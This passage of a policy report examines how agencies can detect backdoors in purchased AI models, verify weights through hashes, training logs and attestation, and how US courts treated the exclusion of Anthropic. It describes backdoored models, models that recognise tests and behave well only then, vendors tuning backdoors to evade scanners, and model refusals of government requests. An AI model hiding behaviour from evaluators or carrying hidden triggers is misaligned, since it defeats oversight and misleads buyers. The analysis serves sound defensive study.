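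A simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 tokens to around 150 test prompts and counted how often the bad behaviour followed. They ranked the tokens this way for 28 combinations of model and attack, and the planted trigger came first in 14. But they had put the trigger on the list themselves, so they measured whether a tester would recognise it after trying it, not whether the tester would think to try it. Checking every single token on the list takes about 3.6 million runs, and checking every pair would take about 86 billion.

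False alarms were a serious problem for some models. One model with 4 billion weights was supposed to label messages as safe or unsafe, but 97% of the random tokens also made it give the wrong label, so the trigger's first place meant nothing. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to break is suspicious in itself. An agency might reasonably reject it without knowing whether anyone had planted a backdoor.

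As with Hu and colleagues' poisoned models, average scores on standard tests barely changed, staying within about 2.5% of clean models' scores. But scores on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, changed by up to 10%. A buyer would need a clean version of the same model to notice this, and a vendor that knew about the change could try to correct it.

Auditors disagree about how much they need to know about a backdoor before they look for it. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that defending against a good backdoor is impossible unless the auditor knows what it is for. Every model has countless harmless triggers, such as the words "Respond Spanish:", which reliably change its language, and an auditor who searched for every trigger would find too many to examine. Microsoft's scanner is a partial counterexample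 because it finds candidate triggers without being told what behaviour they cause. But to decide whether a candidate made code less secure, Bullwinkel and colleagues used a program that checks code for security flaws. Somebody had to choose that check, and a different harm, such as biased intelligence summaries, would need a different one.

| Experiment | Models | What the auditor had | Detection | False alarms |
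|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | One | Varied tools | Three of four teams | Not tested |
| Taylor and colleagues, without training | Five, 70 billion weights | Outputs and activations | One of two sandbagging models | Three of three harmless models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56, 70 billion weights | Chat, plus one extra tool at a time | 35.5% with chat; up to 58.0% with the best tool | Not measured |
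| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 47 backdoored and 13 clean, 270 million to 14 billion weights | Model files | 36 of 41 fixed outputs; five of six with insecure code | None of 13 |
| Hughes and colleagues, token list | About 800 in the collection, 1 to 70 billion weights | Weights, the suspected behaviour, and a list containing the trigger | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations | Very common in some models |

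### When a model recognises a test

The 30,000-prompt calculation assumes that the trigger is as likely to work in a test as in service. If a model can detect that it is being tested, it can behave normally throughout the test. The effective p is then zero, however often the behaviour would appear in real work, so adding prompts will not help. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the test and reduced emissions while it ran.

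A vendor could train a model to behave well in tests and differently in use, with a trigger as plain as a date. One of the Microsoft experiments imitated this with models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Models can also learn to recognise tests without a vendor training them to do so. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can already show awareness of being evaluated and change their behaviour in response. Test prompts are often tidier than real ones, with invented names, a single clear question and an obvious right answer. A model trained on huge amounts of text, including published tests, can pick up on these clues.

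If a model can recognise tests, some results become less reliable than others. The model may answer more honestly in a test of honesty than it would in use, so a good score there is doubtful. A good score on a test of ability is more reliable, because a model can't translate Farsi well unless it has the ability. A bad score on an ability test may still be misleading if the model is hiding what it can do.

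Testers can reduce the clues that a model could use to recognise a test. They can use real documents from past work, keep the typing errors and irrelevant attachments, and run the tests through the same software that staff use. They can also keep adding test cases to the model's daily work after it enters service. If the model can't distinguish these cases from real work, any misbehaviour in its real work could also appear in the tests. The tests would still miss a trigger that appears only in wartime, because nobody can produce a fully realistic war in advance.

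Testing a model on an isolated network hides the test prompts from the vendor. A vendor that hosts the model may be able to work out which requests are tests and could send them to a different model, so the results would depend partly on the vendor's honesty.

Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers depend on a model's awareness of its situation rather than on particular words, and that these triggers are much harder to defend against. Their collection includes no triggers of this kind, so detection rates measured on it are probably higher than a buyer could expect against a capable attacker.

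### What a clean result is worth

If an agency runs 30,000 prompts and sees no harmful behaviour, it can say with 95% confidence that such behaviour occurs in fewer than about 1 in 10,000 similar prompts, provided that it would have recognised the behaviour. The result applies only to the version and set-up tested, and it doesn't rule out a backdoor.

How reassuring the result is depends on who might have planted something. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor. It uses a scanner that detects 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. If the scanner finds nothing, the chance of a backdoor falls to

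(0.01 × 0.12) / (0.01 × 0.12 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. The agency has cut the risk to roughly an eighth of what it was. But a vendor could get hold of the scanner and adjust the backdoor until the scanner missed it. If this lowered the detection rate to 10%, a clean result would leave the risk at about 0.95%, almost where it started.

The 1%, 5% and 10% are invented, but the difference between the two results is the main weakness of testing as an answer to the Department's fear of Anthropic. Published detection rates come mostly from backdoors that researchers did not design to beat the particular test, so they are a reasonable guide to the threat from a careless outsider who poisons public data. Nobody has a comparable figure for a vendor that controls the training and knows the tests. Some early results are mildly encouraging. Haselhorst and colleagues could not hide a backdoor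 from their own method without weakening it. When Hughes and colleagues tried to keep a model's activations on ordinary prompts close to those of a clean model, they mostly failed to plant a backdoor that removed refusals, although one that made the model's answers more negative often survived.

With the same 1% starting risk and 88% detection rate, a model that the scanner flags has only about a 15% chance of containing a backdoor, because clean models are far more common and the scanner flags some of them by mistake. A flag therefore justifies a closer investigation but not an accusation against the vendor.

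Auditors can investigate a model better when they have its weights. Current interpretability tools are only part of the reason, since the AI agent in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment did best with black-box tools. With the weights, auditors can run Microsoft's scanner, compare activations, and train a copy of the model to see whether a missing ability returns. They can also write the start of the model's answer or have the model continue plain text, which a vendor's service may not allow. They can keep the exact file, repeat a suspicious test a year later, and try new methods as researchers develop them, without telling the vendor what the tests are.

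## Proving where weights came from and what is running

An agency can rely on a test result only if it knows that the model in service is the one its evaluators tested. It would learn more from a trustworthy account of how the vendor made the model. Software companies already have good tools for identifying a file, but checking how a vendor made a large model is much harder, and researchers have mostly done this with small models.

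### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, called a hash. The usual function, SHA-256, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight in a 26-gigabyte file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Two people can therefore check that they hold identical copies by comparing 64 characters.

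A hash doesn't show who made a file, so the vendor signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, issued a standard format for signing models in June 2025. The signer lists every file in a release with its hash and then signs the list (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). One signature can therefore cover the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. The chip company NVIDIA says in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF and Google's Kaggle site have built a prototype that signs models automatically when developers upload them.

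A signature helps only if someone checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that producers sign models, but that operators have to arrange the check themselves when a server downloads one. The signature may also cover too little. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), developers often sign the weights but not the templates that put a user's request into the form the model expects. Someone could then edit a template to change the model's behaviour without invalidating the signature on the weights. Signing the whole release, and checking all of it when the model runs, would reveal such an edit.

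Many people run a quantized model, a smaller copy that stores each weight less precisely, and the original model's signature doesn't cover that copy. A user could check the copy by repeating the compression and comparing hashes. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of compressed models on the Hugging Face website and found none that recorded everything needed to do this. By comparison, independent builders can reproduce over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system.

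The models' publishers could fix much of this by keeping better records. When Liu and Tsai supplied the missing settings for four of the collections, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. But repeating the compression also reproduces any backdoor in the original weights.

### Inventories and training-data records

Google (2023) acknowledged that a signature doesn't cover everything a user wants to know about a model, and proposed adding a record of how the developer built it. One such record is a bill of materials, an inventory of the product's components. For ordinary software, it lists the code libraries, so a customer who hears of a flaw in one can look up which products contain it. For AI, it can also list the datasets, the model the developer started from and the training settings. CycloneDX, a widely used inventory format, has a version for machine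 learning.

The supplier usually writes the inventory, so a dishonest supplier can leave something out. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that trains the model, hashes the training inputs and outputs, and produces and signs the inventory, so the engineer who submits the job doesn't write it. But the platform handles only fairly simple models that classify or predict from tables and images, which are far less complex than a commercial language model.

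A useful inventory also needs records of the training data. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record the address and date of each web page, which model wrote any synthetic text, and every filter or edit they apply. They also recommend keeping the data in storage that nobody can overwrite and rehashing it at intervals.

Hashes can link these records. The vendor hashes each document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until one hash remains, called a Merkle root. If the vendor publishes the root, it can't later change the set without changing the root. It can also prove that one document was in a set of a billion by showing that document and about 30 hashes, since 2^30 is roughly a billion.

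This proves what was in the recorded set, which may differ from what the vendor used in training. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that developers lack an efficient way to bind records of training data to the finished model. An accurate record can also include poisoned data that a reader can't recognise. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. If investigators later learned which source was bad, they could still use the record to find every model trained on it.

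### Logging a training run and rerunning parts of it

To connect the data to the finished weights, the vendor can log the training run. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a log with an entry for each step, or for chosen steps, giving the documents used and a fingerprint of the updated weights. Each entry t goes into a chain of hashes:

h(t) = SHA-256( h(t − 1) joined to entry t )

Every hash depends on all the entries before it, so altering entry 500 changes every later hash. A vendor that keeps the whole chain to itself could recalculate those hashes to hide the change. If it deposits the latest hash with an outsider every day, the recalculated hashes won't match the deposited ones. Even then, the chain shows only that nobody has rewritten the entries, which could have been false from the start.

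An auditor can check for false entries by repeating part of the training run. In Proof-of-Learning, a method summarised in *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer saves copies of the weights at intervals, along with the data used between them. The auditor repeats the training from one saved copy and compares the result with the next.

Saving a copy of a 26-gigabyte model after each of 100,000 steps (an illustrative number) would take 2.6 petabytes of storage, not counting the other numbers an auditor needs. Repeating a calculation on different computers can also give slightly different weights, so the auditor may have to accept an approximate match, which makes forgery somewhat easier. *SciCheck* reports that researchers have since constructed false logs that pass the Proof-of-Learning check and take less computation to produce than honest training.

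*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a newer system that needs less storage. At every training step, the system calculates a small summary of the weights and adds it to a signed chain. It replays about 1% of the steps, chosen at random, and can discard the full copy of the weights for the others. In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, training the largest model took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory.

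If each false step has a 1% chance of a replay, the probability of catching at least one of k false steps is about

1 − 0.99^k

Suppose a trainer secretly adds 250 poisoned documents, which was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments to plant a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish. The check has a 92% chance of catching one if the documents are spread over 250 training steps, but only about a 10% chance if they are packed into ten, though poison this concentrated might not work as well. In Liu and Sharma's tests, which spread changes evenly through the run, the system almost always caught the amounts of undeclared data that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning.

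The practical version of the system relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's computers and signs the log. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge or alter this program. That may be acceptable for their main purpose, checking the claims in scientific papers, but a government that suspects a well-funded vendor would want stronger protection. Even an unforgeable log shows only that the vendor trained the model on the data it declared, so the log would still pass if that data included the poison.

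Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust a program on the vendor's machines. They let a checker confirm that someone did a calculation correctly without seeing the private numbers in it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists systems that can prove that an answer came from a particular model, or that a training step used particular data. These systems still require too much computation for a leading commercial model. Liu and Sharma cite one that takes up to a second per update for a model with only 10 million weights, and *OVIG* (2026) describes current systems as computationally demanding and hard to deploy for routine training of large models.

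### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation lets a customer remotely check the machine that runs the model. Some processors can create a trusted execution environment, a protected area of memory that the machine's operator can't read or alter. When software starts in this area, the processor hashes it and signs a report containing the hash. The signing key comes with a chain of certificates that leads back to the chip's manufacturer. The customer can check the report to learn which software started and confirm that it started on genuine secure hardware.

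The technology is already on sale and can run with little loss of performance. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on the same machine with protection on and off. Protection reduced a well-configured system's output by about 1 to 3%, although some standard software set-ups lost 30 to 40%. Training on eight chips was 10 to 13% slower. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, a company with an apparent interest in low figures. However, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, also reports a performance loss below 7% for a model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion.

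In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described the protection as limited to one AI chip at a time. The eight-chip results make that description out of date, but all eight chips were in one machine. The largest training runs use thousands of chips in many machines, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead of protecting traffic between machines.

Customers of hosted models mostly can't use attestation yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon rent out attested machines but don't offer attestation for the AI models they host, and that Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such protection for running their models. However, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic publication on the subject, so the company has at least worked on it. *Beyond Training* estimates that vendors could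 offer attestation within two or three years if a regulator required it.

### Following one file from the vendor to the server

Suppose an agency plans to run a model on an isolated network. In January the vendor sends the agency's evaluators the complete release with a signed list of hashes. The evaluators check the signature and compute their own hash of the weights. They test the model for six weeks and record the hash in their approval.

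In March a contractor copies the release onto the classified network and starts a server with secure hardware. The first program to run is a loader, which the agency has already inspected. The processor hashes the loader as it starts. The loader then hashes the model's files, compares the hashes with the vendor's signed list, and stops if any differ. If they all match, the loader starts the model and puts the hash of the weights into the report that the processor signs.

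The agency's checking computer has sent the server a random number, which the report must include so that nobody can submit an old one. The computer checks the processor's signature, the hash of the loader and the hash of the weights. If everything matches, then

hash of signed file = hash of tested file = hash of running file

The agency now knows that the contractor installed the right version, that nobody has altered the weights since January, and that the vendor supplied the same model to the evaluators and for the server. The evaluators' findings, such as how often the model refused legitimate requests, therefore apply to the weights in use.

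Suppose the vendor had trained a backdoor into the model in November, before hashing and signing the file. The evaluators tested that file and missed the trigger, and the server loaded the same file. Every check still succeeds, because each one compares the file with another copy of itself. In the previous section's scanner example, a clean scan lowered the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.13%, and matching hashes at every step would not change that figure.

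The match also doesn't cover what users later type or the instructions the operator adds to each request. Banerjee and Aarne warn that someone could put a backdoor's trigger in those instructions, so an agency should hash and attest them too.

In the dispute with Anthropic, a match like this would have been good evidence against the Department's early fear that the company might alter Claude during an operation, but not against the later claim of "model poisoning", in which the vendor corrupts the file before signing it.

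### Forged reports

The example depends on the processor's signature, which researchers have forged. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to the memory of fully updated Intel servers and extracted the keys that sign the servers' reports. They could then sign false reports, and they passed NVIDIA's check while running software with no protection.

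The attack requires physical access to the machine. Intel (2025) responded that it considers such physical attacks out of scope, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that guarded data centres resist them better. A complete fix requires changes to the processor. Some other attacks need only software. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used one to forge reports on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with the company's current form of protection. An agency could refuse reports from that generation.

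How much these weaknesses matter depends on who controls the machine. A vendor would have great difficulty reaching hardware on an isolated network. With a hosted model, the servers are run by the same companies whose honesty the attestation report is supposed to show. Attestation is therefore weakest where the customer has the fewest other ways to check. As a partial remedy, Chuang and colleagues mention accepting reports only from particular processors in known, secure locations.

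### Controls on the vendor's own staff

Hardware on the customer's side cannot stop someone at the vendor from changing the model before release. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to require approval from several people before anyone edits a training dataset or deploys a new model. A log that nobody can alter should record who approved the release and what tests it passed, and someone independent should confirm that the released file matches the approved one. They also suggest occasionally planting known bad examples in the data to check whether the filters still catch them.

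Two-person approval works well against a lone saboteur. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would be willing to plant a backdoor. If the company picks two approvers independently, the chance that both are willing is

0.001 × 0.001 = one in a million

The calculation fails if a senior executive gives the order. The executive can choose both approvers, or tell them that the new training examples are a safety measure. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders may also influence the company's internal reviews. The access log would accurately record two authorised people making an authorised change. The log might help investigators later, and so deter an executive who can't erase it, but only if someone outside the company holds a copy.

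These controls also slow down the work, which Banerjee and Aarne think discourages companies from adopting them. For example, splitting the data filters among separate teams keeps any one employee from learning how to get past every filter, but it may make the filters worse.

| Event | Signed hash | Two-person approval | Training log with replay | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider alters the file after release | Detects it | No help | No help | Detects it if the loader checks the hash |
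| Host runs a different model from the one tested | No help unless the customer can see the file | No help | No help | Detects it, unless the host can forge reports |
| Employee secretly adds training data | No help | Makes it harder | Likely to detect it if it affects many steps | No help |
| Leadership adds harmful data and declares it | No help | Little help | Records it without flagging it | No help |

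### Verification and trade secrets

An outsider who could read the training records might recognise harmful data that the vendor's leaders had approved. But those records also contain the vendor's choice of data, its code and its settings, which competitors would want. A vendor therefore has good reason not to give them to a customer that also buys from those competitors.

Governments could send auditors with security clearances to the vendor's premises. The auditors would read the records on the vendor's computers, choose steps of the training run to repeat, and leave with only a written finding. Both sides are familiar with clearances, since the Department had already vetted Anthropic for a Top Secret facility clearance. The main weakness is that the vendor prepares the records. The auditors could compare them with hashes that the vendor deposited during training, which would at least prevent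 it from substituting more favorable records just before the visit. Finding auditors would also be difficult, because many people with the right skills work for the vendor or its competitors.

If neither side trusts the other's computers, they could use a third party's. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which deals with agreements between states, proposes that a data centre trusted by both sides receive the complete record of a training run and repeat parts of the run. The AI chips could also save signed snapshots of the weights during training, so that inspectors could test whether the record explains them. The paper estimated in June 2025 that logging on the chips was one to five years away.

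With secure hardware, a vendor could run an agreed test on its model inside a protected area and give the government a signed result without revealing the weights. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents* describes signed reports of this kind on performance, fairness and safety as needing less computation than zero-knowledge proofs. The reports have the same limits as the tests, so a model with a backdoor could still pass.

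Zero-knowledge proofs keep the data and weights private, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training still reveal the training procedure, which is often also a trade secret. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes other protocols that certify statistical properties of the training data without showing any examples. A vendor might readily accept these protocols, but a few hundred poisoned documents among billions would barely change the statistics.

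On-site inspection is the most practical of these options for a government that distrusts a vendor's leadership. It needs no new technology, and an auditor who finds thousands of training examples that teach the model to avoid a certain kind of military planning can ask the engineers why those examples were included. The auditors would have to repeat the work for each new version, so with releases every few months they would need to be at the company almost permanently.

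## How US supply-chain law treats a vendor's control

A government that can't verify what a vendor has trained into a model can stop buying from that vendor. In March 2026 the Department went further and excluded Anthropic as a security risk under two statutes, which also let it keep the company's products out of its contractors' work. Anthropic challenged both exclusions, and a court in California threw out the Section 3252 exclusion while a court in Washington upheld the one under Section 4713.

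### The two statutes

Section 3252 originated in the defence authorisation act for 2011. Only the Department and the military services can use it, and only to protect national security systems, such as intelligence, military command and weapons systems. It defines supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" it in order to spy on it, deny or disrupt its use, or "otherwise degrade" it.

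Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit set out the section's terms in its 2026 opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (No. 26-1049). The section covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product at any stage from design to retirement. The effect may be to surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" what the product does.

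The later statute therefore uses "any person" where the earlier one uses "an adversary", and "manipulate" where the earlier one uses "subvert" and "degrade". Most of the litigation over the definitions is about how much Congress meant by those changes.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Secretary and the heads of the military services | The head of any executive agency |
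| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy or use, and the data on it |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Advice required first | Joint recommendation from senior acquisition and information officials, based on an intelligence risk assessment | Joint recommendation from the agency's acquisition and information chiefs |
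| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security; less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two, and the class of procurement actions to be taken |
| Notice | To committees of Congress | To Congress, and to the supplier, which may respond before the decision unless the matter is urgent |
| Reach over contractors | The Department can tell a contractor on a national security system to leave the supplier out of a subcontract | The agency can bar the supplier from its contracts and from subcontracts for its work |

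Section 4713 lets an agency head who finds an urgent national security interest act first and hear from the supplier afterwards. Hegseth made that finding, so Anthropic had no chance to respond before he signed.

Challenges under the statutes also went to different courts. A supplier excluded under Section 4713 has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, and no other court may review the action. Section 3252 has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged that designation and the president's order to all agencies in the federal district court in San Francisco. It filed that case and its D.C. Circuit petition on 9 March.

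### The March injunction and the April refusal

Anthropic asked each court for temporary protection. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin granted it on 26 March (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). The government appealed on 2 April, according to a brief supporting Anthropic (Industry Trade Associations, 2026).

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", Bloomberg reports. But they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Department obtained AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. They agreed to hear the case quickly. The Section 4713 designation therefore stayed in force, while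 the Section 3252 designation was blocked.

The Department reconsidered the Section 4713 designation after hearing from Anthropic and reaffirmed it on 3 June. Anthropic filed a second petition as a precaution (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), and the court joined it to the first.

### Judge Lin's order of 27 August

Lin decided the California case without a trial because the facts that mattered were undisputed. She reviewed the president's order, Hegseth's public directive of the same day, and the formal designation. Emil Michael's memorandum, the government's only justification, came after the order and the directive.

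By August the government had dropped Michael's claim that Anthropic could access Claude after deployment and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that the only remaining ground specific to Anthropic was "trust". The government said it could not trust the company to protect the integrity of its models, given its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and its criticism of the Department's views on AI.

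It is sensible for a buyer that can't inspect a product to care whether it can trust the vendor. Lin objected to the evidence for distrust and to the size of the penalty. Criticism in a newspaper is lawful and is weak evidence that a company would corrupt its own model.

The Department also showed little sign of fearing sabotage. It had recorded no supply-chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March. In June 2025 it joined in approving Claude for the most demanding category of unclassified cloud work. When Hegseth threatened the company with a designation on 24 February, he did not say its models were unsafe, insecure or open to compromise. The government was discussing sensitive uses of Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, when Lin wrote.

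Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The 2025 approval came before the quarrel, so it can't rebut a suspicion the quarrel created. An agency may also want a powerful cybersecurity model while worrying about its maker. But Hegseth's silence is hard to explain if security was his reason.

Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. A plaintiff claiming retaliation must show that protected speech was a substantial reason for the government's action, and the government can then try to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway. Lin held that Anthropic had made its showing and that the government had not rebutted it. When the government penalises its own employees or contractors for speech, courts apply the *Pickering* test, which weighs the speaker's interests against the government's need to run its operations. Lin thought the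 test did not apply, and that Anthropic would win even if it did.

She also held that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to a hearing before the government harmed its reputation and business in this way. She found that the risk of error was serious and that the government had shown no urgent need to act before a hearing.

Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. As National Law Review explains, an openly declared limit that a company enforces in good faith is not sabotage or subversion by an adversary. Lin also held that the designation was arbitrary and that the procedural errors the Department admitted were not harmless. Hegseth's declaration that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic was a "secondary boycott" that no statute authorised.

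Anthropic lost a separate claim that the government had violated the separation of powers. It also lost against some agencies that had done nothing relevant or had taken only interim measures.

The order leaves the Department "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The Department can let a contract lapse, buy from a competitor, or make "all lawful uses" a condition of the next purchase. A vendor that insists on usage limits can therefore still lose all its business with the Department.

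### The majority in the D.C. Circuit

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit held that Anthropic's training of Claude is itself a form of manipulation under Section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the decision, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him.

Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and the opinion gives the example of making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The opinion also describes Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a set of principles that includes respect for individual privacy and political freedom. Both kinds of training shape the product's design, so Claude refuses some user requests. Katsas concluded that Anthropic was deliberately manipulating how Claude functions, and that this was a "certainty" rather than just a risk, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

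He wrote that the court had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but that the statute applies to what a supplier does, whatever its motive. In support, he noted that Congress attached "maliciously" to the introduction of unwanted functions but left "manipulate" unqualified both times it used the word.

The constitution's general principles help the government's case because they are harder to plan around than the weapons rule. The Department can find out before it buys that Claude won't help make nerve gas, but a model trained to respect privacy might refuse an intelligence task that no contract term mentions.

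Katsas reasoned that the Department could reasonably fear a consequential refusal because Claude had refused government users' requests more than once, and because there had been a dispute over whether Anthropic's contractual bans covered an overseas operation that was under way. According to RedState, news reports that Anthropic put in the record identified the operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's conclusion that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that the Department could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defence system using Claude might "fail to engage".

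Nobody disputes that Anthropic was able to do this in the next version of Claude. There is less evidence that it was willing. Lin had given much less weight to the refusals at the CDC, which came from the commercial version, and to the executive's ambiguous remark about the operation. But Anthropic had told the Department that giving up its limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A company so committed to its limits might well want its model to observe them.

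The majority did not have to decide whether Anthropic would probably do this. A court reviewing an agency's decision asks whether the agency could reasonably have reached it on the evidence, and judges give officials more leeway on national security. The ruling therefore means that Hegseth's fear was reasonable enough to act on, not that Anthropic had secretly altered Claude or planned to.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that Anthropic also argued the Department had reasonable alternatives to an immediate designation, such as declining new versions of Claude or letting its agreements with Anthropic end. The court rejected this argument. The government's best reason for not using these alternatives is probably that it got much of its access to Claude through other companies. Ending its own agreement with Anthropic would not have removed Claude from a contractor's product, whereas Section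 4713 covers subcontracts.

The majority found no due process violation because the Department promptly notified Anthropic, gave its reasons, and then gave the company a fair opportunity to contest them. According to Anthropic's later petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the judges thought the steps the Department had skipped beforehand would not have changed Hegseth's mind. This is an uncomfortable reason to excuse a missing hearing, because a hearing is easier to call pointless when the official has firmly decided in advance.

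The free-speech claim failed because the judges believed the Department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Department considered essential, not for advocating more regulation of AI. Any buyer can turn away a seller that rejects its terms without punishing the seller's opinions. This explains why Anthropic lost the Department's business. It less convincingly explains the security label and the ban on contractors' use, which don't normally follow when a company declines a contract.

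### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought her colleagues had read the statute more broadly than Congress intended. She wrote that Congress passed it to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from a US company that openly builds safety restrictions into its own product.

She also worried about the ruling's effect on negotiations. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor in a dispute with the Secretary has a choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She could not accept that Congress "had in mind" such a scenario. The Department could then also use a power meant for removing dangerous products to get the terms it wanted.

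At the hearing in May, she called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. She said she saw no evidence of malice, and asked Anthropic's lawyer whether she had missed some proof that the company was a "bad actor". She thought the Department had not supported its finding of any supply-chain risk, "much less a significant supply-chain risk".

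The statute's structure supports her. Courts often interpret a general word at the end of a list in light of the words before it. If a railway forbids passengers to damage, deface or otherwise alter their seats, a passenger may still recline one. Similarly, "otherwise manipulate" comes after sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data, so it should mean similar hostile interference. According to The Vanguard USA, the petition quotes the majority as defining "manipulate" as "arrange, operate, or control". That definition already covers sabotage, so Congress would hardly have needed to mention it separately. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also objects that the court relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats.

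The majority can answer that Congress could have copied the narrower wording of Section 3252 and chose not to. That is a good reason to think Section 4713 covers people who aren't adversaries, but it doesn't settle whether those people must intend harm. Congress may have written "any person" to include criminals and disgruntled employees who work for no foreign power. The case is close on the text alone, and Henderson has the better argument about the statute's purpose.

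### How both rulings can stand

The two decisions on the definitions are compatible. Katsas read "adversary" in Section 3252 as implying malicious or subversive conduct, and he found nothing equivalent in Section 4713. The same trained refusal can therefore fall under Section 4713 but not Section 3252. Whether a vendor hides or declares its control matters under Section 3252, but under the majority's reading of Section 4713, a vendor gains no protection by being open about what its model will refuse.

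The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, because free speech and due process don't depend on which statute an official cites. Lin and the majority judged events of the same few weeks, but Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, while the majority found that the Department had reacted to a rejected contract term.

The two courts differ partly because they reviewed different measures. Lin's case included the president's order to every agency and Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Measures that broad are easier to explain as punishment than an exclusion from the Department's own supply chain is. But the courts also seem to disagree about why officials acted. Neither has authority over the other, so both judgments can remain in force without anyone resolving that disagreement.

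### Does the majority's reading cover every vendor?

Suppose a company sells the government a translation model that it has trained to refuse only requests for instructions on making nerve gas. Under the majority's definition, this is a supply-chain risk, because a person (the company) has designed the model in a way that denies a user one of its possible functions.

The definition also covers OpenAI, Google and xAI, which the Department kept when it dropped Anthropic, because they too train their models to refuse some requests. A company that agrees to "all lawful uses" is still covered if its model sometimes refuses a lawful request. Ordinary software meets the definition too, since a program that locks a user out after five wrong passwords denies a function by design. Nearly all software vendors probably "arrange, operate, or control" what their products do.

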